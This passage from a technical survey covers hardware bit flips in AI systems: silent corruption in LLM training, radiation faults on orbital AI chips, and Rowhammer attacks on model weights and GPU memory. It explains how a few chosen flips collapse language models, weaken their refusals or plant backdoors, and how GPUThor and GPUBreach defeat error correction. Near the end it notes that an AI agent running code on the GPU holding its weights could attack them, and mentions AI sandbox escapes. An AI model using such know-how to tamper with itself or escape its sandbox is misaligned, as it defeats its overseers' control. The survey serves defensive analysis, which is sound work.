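*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that bit errors are independent. It reports on more than three million hours of simulating faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting bit errors, which were "structured rather than independent" and formed regular patterns that followed the way the GPU groups its calculations. A scheme that assumes isolated flips would therefore misjudge many of the errors that arise during computation.

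### What silent errors do to training

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they made calculation errors without reporting them. The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. Their software fixed the order of every operation, so any two healthy machines gave identical results, and any difference within a pair came from the fault.

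To see how errors build up, they first copied the healthy machine's results over the faulty machine's after each part of the calculation. The worst machine got about 3% of the values wrong in one part of the network. Others got fewer than one in a billion wrong, and three made no errors in this test. Some wrong values were off by more than a hundred times the size of the correct value. The errors came in bursts, separated by long stretches without errors.

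Next they let errors accumulate within a single training step and then reset the weights. The error in the step's gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate over a whole training run. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, stayed almost identical on the healthy and faulty machines, but the weights drifted apart. They drifted at similar rates on most of the faulty machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and that further training then widens the gap.

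A hardware fault that changes the path of training doesn't always make the resulting model worse. When used to fine-tune an existing model to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On a set of mathematics questions, several of these models disagreed with the healthy one on more than a third of the answers, but shuffling the training data on a healthy machine changed even more answers. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the resulting model scored zero on a reading test where the healthy model scored 91%. The same machine trained normal models for other tests. On machines where the loss jumped earlier, training had time to recover.

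These experiments probably exaggerate the harm in one way, because each model trained entirely on a faulty machine, while in a large run one bad machine does only a small share of the work. But the runs were also short, and errors have more time to do damage in a long run. The experiments do show that hardware can be faulty even when the loss looks normal, since one machine constantly corrupted the calculations without affecting the loss.

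Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable for catching these errors and thought that repeating some of the computation might be the best remedy. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) reduced the amount of computation that had to be repeated. They simulated faults while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights, and repeated only the latest training step when they detected a suspicious update to the weights. This largely prevented lasting harm.

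In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for where faults matter most. They found that errors in calculating how much attention a model gives each earlier word had lasting effects on training, so they repeat that calculation. They also monitor other parts of the network and rescale the gradients. Together these measures add 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time, whereas running everything three times would add 200%. Both studies used small models and simulated faults, and defects in real machines may behave differently.

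### AI chips in orbit

Several companies want to run AI in space, where sunlight is plentiful but radiation causes many more errors. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one of Google's Trillium AI chips and its host computer in a proton beam. The work is part of Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for data centres made of satellites.

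The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation dose. A well-shielded chip in the planned orbit was estimated to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 in five years. In stress tests, the fast memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, but nothing failed permanently from the accumulated dose at up to 15,000. Temporary errors were more frequent. The last column below is calculated from the measured rates and the estimated dose.

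| Event | Average dose per event | Expected frequency in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in a typical AI task | 17 rads | 9 a year |
| Memory error too large for the code to correct | 44 rads | 3 or 4 a year |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rads | 1 in about 3 years |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rads | 1 in 3 years |

A chip that runs a model once a second would silently get about one result in three million wrong. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this probably acceptable for using a model, but say the effect on training needs further study. If 10,000 such chips trained a model together, one of them would make a silent error about every six minutes. Meta's 16,000 GPUs on the ground had one interruption from silent corruption every nine days, counting only the errors that somebody traced.

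Manufacturers can harden chips against radiation, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules this out for AI in orbit because hardened chips are expensive, slower and several generations behind. It relies instead on error correction and recovery. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that a reliable AI chip is not enough, because radiation can also corrupt the drivers, the scheduler and the operating system. It recommends using memory error correction and scrubbing together with duplicated calculations for critical tasks, saved copies of progress, and checks on outputs. A satellite could strengthen these protections in parts of its orbit where radiation is worse.

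*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test that supports the concern about other components. An unprotected chip ran an image-recognition network in a proton beam, which was either narrow enough to cover only the chip or wide enough to also cover its memory and the surrounding circuits. All nine failures began under the wide beam. Some stopped the system, and others silently changed its output.

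Tests in orbit have begun. *Space-CIM* (2026) mentions the first Nvidia H100 GPU to work in space, which trained a small language model. Beals (2025) announced in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* that Google would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. The first will carry four AI chips and run them for only 15 minutes at a time to avoid overheating, according to *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs* (Haslam, 2026). Nvidia and SpaceX plan to launch a system with 72 GPUs in 2027, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy*. These missions should provide measured error rates to replace estimates from proton beams.

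### Errors that someone chooses

Reliability calculations assume that errors occur at random locations. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 17.5 billion 64-bit memory words. If three bits flip at random, the chance that all three are in the same word, where error correction may treat them as a single flip, is about 3 in 10²¹. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip will put all three in the same word, and attackers have defeated error-correcting memory this way.

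Voting among redundant copies also protects less well against tampering than against random errors. If three copies each err independently 1% of the time, two or more will err together only about 0.03% of the time. But an attacker who can make two copies give the same wrong answer, or who controls the voter, will succeed every time. Adding more copies of the same design may not help much, because an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

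The bound of 2δ still holds under attack, but δ then has to include the chance that an attacker succeeds, which accident rates do not measure.

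## How few changed bits alter what a model does

An attacker who had to change thousands of particular bits would probably fail, because only some of the bits in any given memory chip can be flipped. If changing one bit is enough, an attack is much more likely to succeed, and accidental flips are more worrying too. In simulations, flipping one well-chosen bit has disabled language models with billions of weights. Yet some models behave almost the same after thousands of random flips.

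### How much one bit changes a number

A computer stores each weight as a fixed pattern of bits, and the effect of a flip depends on its position in the pattern. One common 16-bit format has a sign bit s, five exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and ten fraction bits that encode a whole number f. Except at the extreme values of e, the stored number is

$$(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-15}\times\left(1+\frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

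For 0.5, s is 0, e is 14 (01110 in binary) and f is 0. The table expands an example from *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025).

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00195 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.500488 |

In float16, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the number by 65,536. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in language models, uses three of the fraction bits as exponent bits instead, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so one enormous weight can outweigh everything else in the sum and distort what later layers receive.

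Developers often shrink a model by quantising it, which means storing each weight as a small integer and multiplying it by a scale that many weights share. This limits how far flipping one bit of the integer can move a weight. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, and the worst flip, in its top bit, changes it by 128. If the scale maps the largest weight in a group to 127, that flip moves a weight by about the size of that largest weight.

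### How an attacker can cause a flip

The study of deliberate hardware faults began in cryptography. In 1997, Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed that a single miscalculated signature could reveal a device's secret key if the device used a common shortcut for RSA. Researchers have since injected faults by disturbing a chip's supply voltage or clock, or exposing it to electromagnetic pulses or laser light. Lasers require special equipment and an opened chip package (*ROBBIN*; Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Software alone can sometimes cause voltage and clock faults. For example, *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) mentions CLKSCREW, an attack that exploited the power controls of mobile processors.

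Rowhammer also works from software. Computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Each access to a row electrically disturbs nearby rows, which makes their cells leak faster. If a program accesses the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell next to it can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program doesn't have to access the neighbouring row, which may hold another user's data. Every chip has its weak cells in different places because of small variations in manufacturing. Yoongu Kim and colleagues demonstrated the effect systematically in 2014.

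### The first attacks on neural networks

Flipping a single bit in a neural network's weights can make it lose more than 90% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues found at least one such bit in most of the 19 image-recognition models they tested, which stored their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. In most of the models, between 40% and 50% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip alone would make the model lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. Before 2019, neural networks had a reputation for tolerating damage, because they usually lose accuracy only gradually as their weights change.

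In the five models where Hong and colleagues compared the two directions, every damaging flip turned a 0 into a 1. Flipping a 1 to a 0 in the exponent brings a weight closer to zero, which at worst nearly removes it from the calculation. In one of the models, which recognised handwritten digits, 49% of the weights were vulnerable, but an 8-bit version had none.

That result suggested that quantised models might be safe, but it covered only single flips. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, simulated several flips together in quantised models. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is what guessing among its 1,000 categories would achieve. A hundred random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

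The count of 13 flips for ResNet-18 could change with the sample images used in the attack. When Rakin and colleagues attacked a smaller network five times, starting from different sample images, they needed between 7 and 17 flips. Each result is only an upper limit on the smallest number that would work, since a better search might find a smaller set of flips.

A year later, *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) used Rowhammer to produce such flips in real memory. It attacked 12 quantised networks that recognised images or speech. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced each network's accuracy to roughly that of guessing, and the attacks took minutes.

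### Language models

Guo and colleagues simulated single bit flips in seven language models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. They measured performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. In 16-bit format, a single flip reduced each model's score to zero, even though the altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer.

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) attacked four smaller language models by flipping bits in real memory. Quantised models keep a tiny share of their numbers at higher precision, and flips there usually do much more damage. The simulated results in the table are from Guo and colleagues. The real-memory results are from Abumandour and colleagues, and give the average number of flips and the median accuracy afterwards.

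| Model | Flips made in | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Simulation | 1 | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simulation | 1 | 68% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Simulation | 1 | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Simulation | 1 | 77% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Real memory | 67 | 60.4% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Real memory | 64 | 56.5% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Real memory | 66 | 62.2% | 25% |
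| Phi-4-Mini | Real memory | 67 | 63.3% | 25% |

The difference between 0% and 25% may come from the scoring rather than the severity of the damage. Guo and colleagues counted an answer only if it matched the correct one exactly, so a model that produces gibberish scores lower than one that guesses. The 64 to 67 flips in real memory were also more than the attack needed. In simulations of the same attack, the median successful run needed at most 24.

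Guo and colleagues reported the best of three runs and measured each drop on only 100 questions. However, the flips they found using MMLU also lowered Llama 3.1's scores on other tasks, from 89% to zero on judging whether film reviews were positive and from 79% to 32% on school science questions.

Having more weights did not protect a model. Guo and colleagues looked for single bits that could each push a model's accuracy below the level of guessing. They found 53 in a model with 1.7 billion weights, 8 in one with 7 billion, and 40 in one with 14 billion. They tested only the 100 most promising candidates at a time, so the true numbers may be much higher. Restricting the flips to the 8-bit weights made the attack harder. No single flip brought Gemma 3 down to guessing, and it took five to cut its accuracy from 64% to 4%.

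Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, found larger differences between models. In simulation, they flipped, one at a time, the 64 bits that each of five published methods ranked as most damaging. Most of these methods are meant for flipping several bits together. The table adds up the results for all five lists, with losses measured relative to the model's original accuracy.

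| Model | Accuracy before | Bits costing under 10% | Bits costing 10–50% | Bits costing 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.1% | 235 | 83 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 315 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 197 | 3 | 120 |

Llama 2 is less sturdy than it looks in the table, because a flip can reduce it to guessing and still fall in the middle column. Guessing scores 25%, which is more than half of Llama 2's normal accuracy. With one method, 61 of the 64 bits raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 8 to more than 1,000. Gemma 2 withstood nearly all of the flips, but Abumandour and colleagues broke it and three other models in real memory, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another.

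Wang and colleagues also tested models that developers had built by adding image input to these language models. Flipping bits at the same positions damaged the derived models too, even though further training had changed their weights. An attacker could therefore study a public model to learn how to damage a private one derived from it.

Flips in a language model's working memory, called the key-value cache, tend to have subtler effects. Providers often keep one cached copy of an opening text, such as a set of standing instructions, and use it for every request that begins with that text. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) simulated single flips in such a shared copy for Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights. At 13 of the 16 bit positions, the model almost never broke down, but it often gave different answers. In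 one case, the atom it named as an example changed from "Helium" to "Oxygen". Most of the complete breakdowns came from flips in the top exponent bit.

The error affected only requests that used the corrupted text, but it did not fade over the next 100 requests. When a provider shares a cache in this way, a fault can outlast the task during which it occurred.

An attacker may also prefer errors in the weights that are hard to notice. *TFL* (2026) describes an earlier attack, SilentStriker, that makes a language model give wrong answers in fluent text. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report that flipping a few chosen bits can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

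### Random flips

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes a test on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. The model stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials but collapsed in 26 of them (5.2%). In some of those 26, flipping just one of the same bits was enough to reproduce the collapse.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how rare such bits are. Suppose that every collapse had a single critical bit as its cause, and that the model contains K of them. The chance that at least one flips in a trial is then

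$$1-(1-0.0003)^K=0.052$$

which gives a K of about 178, out of some 680 million bits. One random flip would hit a critical bit about once in four million times, while an attacker who knew where these bits were would need only one flip. The estimate is probably too high, because some collapses may have required several flips together.

Abumandour and colleagues made a similar comparison on their four language models. Up to 64 random flips reduced a model to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs, while the same number of flips in the high-precision numbers did so in at least 81.5%. The high-precision numbers make up less than 0.04% of the stored bits, so 64 random flips have at most about a 2.5% chance of hitting any of them. In the model that failed 12.5% of the time, most of the failures must therefore have come from ordinary quantised weights, so protecting only the high-precision numbers would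 not make random flips harmless.

Larger models seem to tolerate a given number of flips better. After 5,000 flips, Yan and colleagues measured accuracies of 4.8% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 58.4% for one with 70 billion. But this comparison overstates the larger model's advantage, because if faults strike every bit equally often, a model with 47 times as many weights of the same size will also have 47 times as many flips.

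Even random flips occasionally stop a model from working, though they usually have no noticeable effect. Averaging over many trials hides this, making the flips look like mild noise that slightly lowers performance each time. A system that runs for long enough, or on enough machines, will eventually fail this way.

### Flips in real memory

Researchers can flip any bit in a simulation, but far fewer in real memory. Abumandour and colleagues cite earlier tests of 40 memory modules, in which the share of bits that Rowhammer could flip ranged from about one in nine million to one in 500.

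Each additional bit that an attack must flip makes it much less likely that the memory will allow all the flips. Abumandour and colleagues calculated the odds for a very resistant module in which one bit in 100 million can flip, assuming that the attacker has examined one gigabyte of it. An attack that needs one exact bit would be possible about 0.26% of the time, while one that needs 28 exact bits would have a chance of about 2 in 10¹¹³. But many different sets of bits can break the same network, and Yao and colleagues succeeded by using flips that their memory could produce.

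Real attacks also flip bits that the attacker didn't intend to change. Yao and colleagues were surprised to find that these extra flips could reduce the damage, so they had to avoid causing them. Roy and colleagues studied the problem in detail for backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever its input contains a trigger. In their tests, the trigger was a small patch in the corner of an image.

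Roy and colleagues ran two earlier backdoor attacks on memory modules from three manufacturers. One of them, OneFlip, needs only one bit flip in theory. On VGG-16, a 32-bit image classifier, unintended flips reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 93.3% to 75.2%, 52.5% and 66.7% on the three modules. Drops this large make a backdoor easy to notice. On a smaller network, OneFlip worked well on the least vulnerable module and badly on the other two.

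The other attack, Don't Knock, plans one flip for each page of memory it targets. On an 8-bit version of VGG-16, it targeted about 100 pages, but the memory produced between 539 and 3,409 flips. The model's ordinary accuracy stayed near 92%, as expected from random flips in quantised weights. The trigger worked only about 63% of the time.

Roy and colleagues' own attack, ROBBIN, takes into account all the flips that a particular module produces. With this attack, the trigger patch worked about 90% of the time on all three modules, and ordinary accuracy stayed above 83%. However, when the smaller of their two networks was undamaged, the patch alone caused the chosen error 49% of the time in 32-bit format and 62% in 8-bit format. The flips therefore account for only part of the 90% success rate.

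An attacker can sometimes damage a model without choosing which bits flip. Hong and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who also knew nothing about the model, using measurements of the flips that Rowhammer had caused in 12 real memory setups. The model stored its weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. On average, 15.6 out of 25 attempts reduced its accuracy by more than a tenth. In the most vulnerable memory, 24 attempts succeeded, while in another only one did.

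The studies differ greatly in how much they let the attacker know and control.

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can flip | Where the flips occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Anything from nothing to the whole model | A chosen bit, or bits at random | Simulation, partly based on measured flips |
| Rakin and colleagues | All the weights and some sample inputs | Any bits | Simulation |
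| Yao and colleagues | All the weights | Chosen bits that the memory can flip | Real memory |
| Guo and colleagues | All the weights and some sample inputs | Any bit | Simulation |
| Wang and colleagues | All the weights of a public model, but not of models built from it | Any one bit | Simulation |
| Yamamoto and Matsuura | Which cached text other users share | Any one bit of that text's cache | Simulation |
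| Roy and colleagues | All the weights, and which bits the memory can flip | Groups of bits that flip together | Real memory |
| Abumandour and colleagues | The model's structure, but not its weights | Unspecified bits in a chosen part of the model | Real memory |

In all three studies that used real memory, the attacker can run an ordinary program on the same machine as the model. Assuming that the attacker knows every weight is realistic for models with public weights, but much less so for a company's private model. This makes the attack by Abumandour and colleagues important even though it needs more flips, because it does not depend on the current values of the weights. For the same reason, it kept working when the model's owner went on training. In simulated tests on six small networks, the accuracy of four fell to the level of guessing in every run, although continued training partly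 repaired the other two.

There is still little evidence from real memory for language models. Yan and colleagues report that physical flips cut the score of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 73.5% to zero, but they document the test poorly. The four models that Abumandour and colleagues attacked had at most 3.8 billion weights and ran from a desktop computer's main memory. Large models usually run from GPU memory, where an attack called GPUHammer showed in 2025 that Rowhammer flips are also possible. Models with 7 to 14 billion weights have collapsed after a single flip only in simulations, which assume that an attacker can flip exactly the right bit without changing any others.

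## Whether hardware protections hold against a deliberate attacker

GPU memory has two main protections against bit flips. Target Row Refresh, a circuit inside the memory chips, looks for rows that a program is accessing unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Error-correcting code (ECC) repairs or reports flips that happen anyway, though on many cards the owner has to turn it on. In 2025 and 2026, researchers bypassed both on one generation of NVIDIA workstation cards, and some of their attacks also took over the host computer.

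### From one model to the whole computer

The first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, described in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), produced only eight bit flips across the four banks, or blocks of memory, tested on an NVIDIA A6000. Eight were enough because the attacker could get another user's data stored where a flip was going to occur. One flip in the exponent of a weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, and the same method reduced the accuracy of all five classifiers tested to below 1%.

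Target Row Refresh did not prevent this, because it can track only a limited number of rows. ECC would have prevented it, since each of the eight flips was the only one in its stretch of memory. NVIDIA therefore advised owners to turn ECC on, which takes up 6.25% of an A6000's memory and can slow a model by up to 10%. In its security bulletin *GPUHammer*, AMD recommends the same feature to owners of its cards with GDDR6, the type of memory in the A6000, reasoning that ECC will either fix any corruption or report it.

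Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers were still renting out NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off by default, despite this advice.

In April 2026, three attacks showed that bit flips in a GPU's memory could compromise the host, the computer that contains the GPU. They targeted the GPU's page tables instead of a model's weights. Page tables record which parts of memory each program may use, and the GPU keeps them in the same memory as its users' data. A program that can alter its own entries can read and change other users' memory, and may then be able to reach the host's memory.

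Two of the three attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, came from teams working independently. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, thought the first GPU attack had left much untested because it was demonstrated with eight bit flips on one card. According to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, researchers have now tested 25 cards with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that both attacks could read and change all of the host's memory, but only when the IOMMU was off. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, and many computers leave it off by default.

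GPUBreach, the third attack, took over the host even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU still confined the card to the memory it was allowed to use, but NVIDIA's driver, the privileged software that manages the card, trusted the data the card had written there. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice, and Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty.

Control of the GPU's memory also allows damage that is harder to notice. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights and other programs' secret cryptographic keys. They also cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library while it was in memory. The weights stayed intact, so checking them would not have revealed the change.

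### How error correction failed

All of these attacks needed ECC to be off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by hammering memory up to 6.6 times as intensively as before. The table gives the number of bit flips per gigabyte of an A6000's memory with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result | Protections that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | ECC |
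| GeForge | 18 | Took over the host | ECC or IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took over the host | ECC |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the host | ECC or IOMMU |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Took over the host | Neither reliably |

On three related cards, GPUThor caused about 73,000 flips per gigabyte (A4000), 75,000 (A4500) and 378,000 (A5000).

The ECC on these cards appears to protect data in groups of 16 bytes. Because it repairs single flips, an attacker has to get at least two into the same group. If n flips land at random among m groups, the expected number of pairs that share a group is about

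$$\frac{n^2}{2m}$$

A gigabyte contains about 67 million groups. GPUHammer's 16 flips per gigabyte would produce about two pairs in a million gigabytes, and GDDRHammer's 758 would produce about one pair in 230 gigabytes. The A5000's rate under GPUThor would produce more than a thousand pairs per gigabyte.

The measurements fit this estimate well. Lin and colleagues found 306 double flips in a quarter of a gigabyte of the A5000's memory, where the formula gives about 265, and 53 in half a gigabyte of the A6000's, where it gives 49. Because the number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, an attack that causes 500 times as many flips causes about 250,000 times as many double flips. ECC could therefore appear fully effective against one attack but fail against another that causes more flips.

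Those counts come from tests with ECC off. GPUThor tested ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented from a cloud provider that did not offer the option to turn it on. Over about a day of hammering in each of four banks, the A6000 reported 94 errors that it could not correct. In one other case, three bits flipped and ECC handled the error as a single flip, changing a fourth bit and recording a successful correction.

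The 94 reported errors amount to roughly one an hour. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives one every two hours, based on a single bank that had 11 in a day. Each error ends every program on the card and leaves it unusable until someone resets it. If a reset takes 18 minutes, as it has on some large systems, an attacker could keep the card out of use for about five and a half hours a day. The card also permanently retires the affected row after each error. After nine errors in one bank in less than 18 hours, the card had no spare rows left there and marked itself as defective. A dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

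By comparison, Meta's training run had about one traced silent error per 400 years of GPU time. The A6000 had one in about four days of hammering, a rate about 36,000 times higher. The cards were different, though, and a single event gives only a rough figure.

### Which cards the attack took over

The GPUThor paper shows that the attack gains full control of the host on the A6000 with ECC on. On the A4000, A4500 and A5000, it shows a takeover only with ECC off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* instead reports full control on all four cards with ECC on.

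The attack took about a minute on each card with ECC off. With ECC on, the attacker needed about four days to find usable errors on the A6000, then less than two minutes to carry out the attack. The attempt could also crash the card and alert its owner.

The silent triple flip allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on. ECC detected the double flips, which made them less useful to an attacker, but the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after each detection. In that time a program could still use the corrupted data, and it needed less than one millisecond to take control of a host whose IOMMU was off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in places suitable for the attack. Detecting an error is therefore not enough if the system doesn't stop immediately.

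### Where the attacks have not worked

GPUThor caused no flips on any of the other cards its developers tested, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and several workstation cards from NVIDIA's newer Ada generation. Another was the A30, which uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked type found in the data-centre chips that run most large models. Lin and colleagues had also found no flips on an A100 with HBM in the GPUHammer study. Tom's Hardware reports that the spring attacks failed on two newer types of graphics memory, GDDR6X and GDDR7.

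Nobody has shown these attacks on the kind of hardware that runs the largest models. But an attack may fail because of its own weaknesses, even if the memory is vulnerable. GPUThor caused about 7,000 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer on the same model of card. TechSpot reports that the attacks from the spring research worked on Ada-generation cards, on which GPUThor's patterns caused no flips. HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have their own error correction, which probably hides single flips, but researchers have defeated this kind of protection in the main memory of ordinary computers.

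Newer server cards, starting with the A100, can respond to a detected error by ending only the affected program, so an attacker would find it harder to shut down the whole card. But their error correction is no stronger. GPUThor predicts that a silent triple flip could still lead to a takeover on these cards, though it found no flips on them.

The attacker must also be able to run a program on the card, although the program needs no special privileges. An attacker could have this access on a card that several customers share, or on a private machine that runs untrusted code. Someone who can only send questions to a model over the internet does not have it. The security company Kaspersky points out that the GPUThor study used older cards.

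An AI agent that can run its own code on a GPU has the access needed for such an attack. If its sandbox runs on the same card as its weights, the agent could in principle attack the memory that holds them. Running the sandbox on a separate machine without a GPU prevents this. The Next Web mentions two cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI systems escaped from sandboxes during tests, but neither involved a hardware fault.

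When TechSpot covered the spring research, before GPUThor, there were no reports of GPU Rowhammer attacks outside laboratories. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks had happened, because an attack that crashes a card may look like an ordinary hardware failure, and one that changes a few weights may leave no record.

### What NVIDIA recommends now

The GPUThor researchers told NVIDIA about their results in April 2026, and CyberInsider (2026) reports that they kept the work private until NVIDIA updated its guidance in August. NVIDIA noted that the attack caused no bit flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e memory tested.

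OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for scientific research, summarised NVIDIA's new guidance for the institutions that run OSG's machines. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now alongside an IOMMU that the owner has confirmed is working. It also advises owners to review which users share a card, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and choose data-centre products where security matters more. A new driver cannot fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory.

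According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. This is consistent with most of the published evidence. Of the 27 errors that GPUThor's developers could use with ECC on, 26 led to a takeover only when the IOMMU was off. The IOMMU did not stop the remaining one, the silent error. An IOMMU also protects only the host, not a model whose weights are on the card.

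Monitoring for errors can also miss an attack. The card counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise may reveal an attack. But the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the card records a silent triple bit flip as a successful correction.

### What secure enclaves promise

ECC and the IOMMU protect the owner of a machine from the programs that run on it. A customer who rents a machine may also want protection from its owner, and a secure enclave is meant to provide this. The processor keeps the customer's program and data in an encrypted region of memory and prevents all other software, including the operating system, from reading it. It also issues an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program and the kind of processor it is running on. The customer can check the signature before sending any weights or private data. Intel and AMD build enclaves into their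 server processors, and NVIDIA offers a GPU version called confidential computing.

This promise covers attacks by software, but Intel and AMD exclude attackers who can open the machine and connect equipment to its memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix demonstrated such an attack, TEE.fail, using a device costing less than $1,000 to observe the encrypted data passing between a processor and its memory. From this data they recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves on fully updated machines, including keys used to sign attestations. They could then defeat the attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs and make an AI workload look protected when it was not.

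TEE.fail reads memory without changing it, but it still makes interference easier to hide. If a machine's owner can forge an attestation, they can alter the model or the program and still send the customer a valid signature. The customer has no other way to examine the machine. The attack requires physical access, which a data centre's staff have. The customer therefore has to trust the staff, although enclaves were supposed to make trust in the owner unnecessary.

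It is less clear how enclaves affect Rowhammer. GPUBreach (Lin et al.) lists the effect of NVIDIA's confidential computing on its attack as unknown. Encryption hides data but does not by itself reveal that the data has changed. If a bit flips in encrypted memory, the processor usually decrypts the whole block containing it into nonsense. That would make it much harder to set a weight or a page-table entry to a chosen value. However, the corrupted block could damage a model more than a single flipped bit in unencrypted memory, because it replaces several weights at once.

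### Stronger protections

Per-Row Activation Counting would deal with Rowhammer at its source by giving each row of memory its own counter and refreshing the neighbouring rows when the count gets too high. Because every row is counted, attackers cannot overload the design by accessing many rows at once, as they can with Target Row Refresh. The design was first proposed for the main memory of ordinary computers. GPUs would need new memory chips to use it, so it cannot help cards already in use. The GPUThor paper notes that nobody has worked out how much such defences would slow a GPU or how much storage they would need.

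Designers could instead use a stronger error-correcting code that can repair several flips at once. An attack would then need more flips, but the code would use more memory and reduce speed. It would also be guaranteed to handle only the number of errors it was designed for, and the increase from GPUHammer to GPUThor shows how quickly the number of flips can grow.

A message authentication code is a better match for a deliberate attacker. The memory controller calculates a short tag from the data and a secret key, stores the tag, and checks it whenever it reads the data back. With a tag of t bits, altered data passes the check with a probability of about

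$$2^{-t}$$

however many bits have changed. For a 32-bit tag, that is about one in four billion. GPUBreach's developers say that such tags on page tables would fully stop their attack. Weights would need tags of their own. Since a tag can show that data has changed but cannot restore it, an attacker could still make the system stop repeatedly.

Separating users reduces what an attacker can reach. The simplest way is to give each customer a whole card, but The Next Web argues that this conflicts with the economics of companies that rent out shared GPUs by the hour. A driver could also keep page tables physically away from ordinary data, so that hammering one does not disturb the other. GPUBreach recommends this, and also recommends that the driver check everything the GPU writes before using it. Neither driver change would protect a model from a hostile program that belongs to the same user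 and has data in neighbouring rows.

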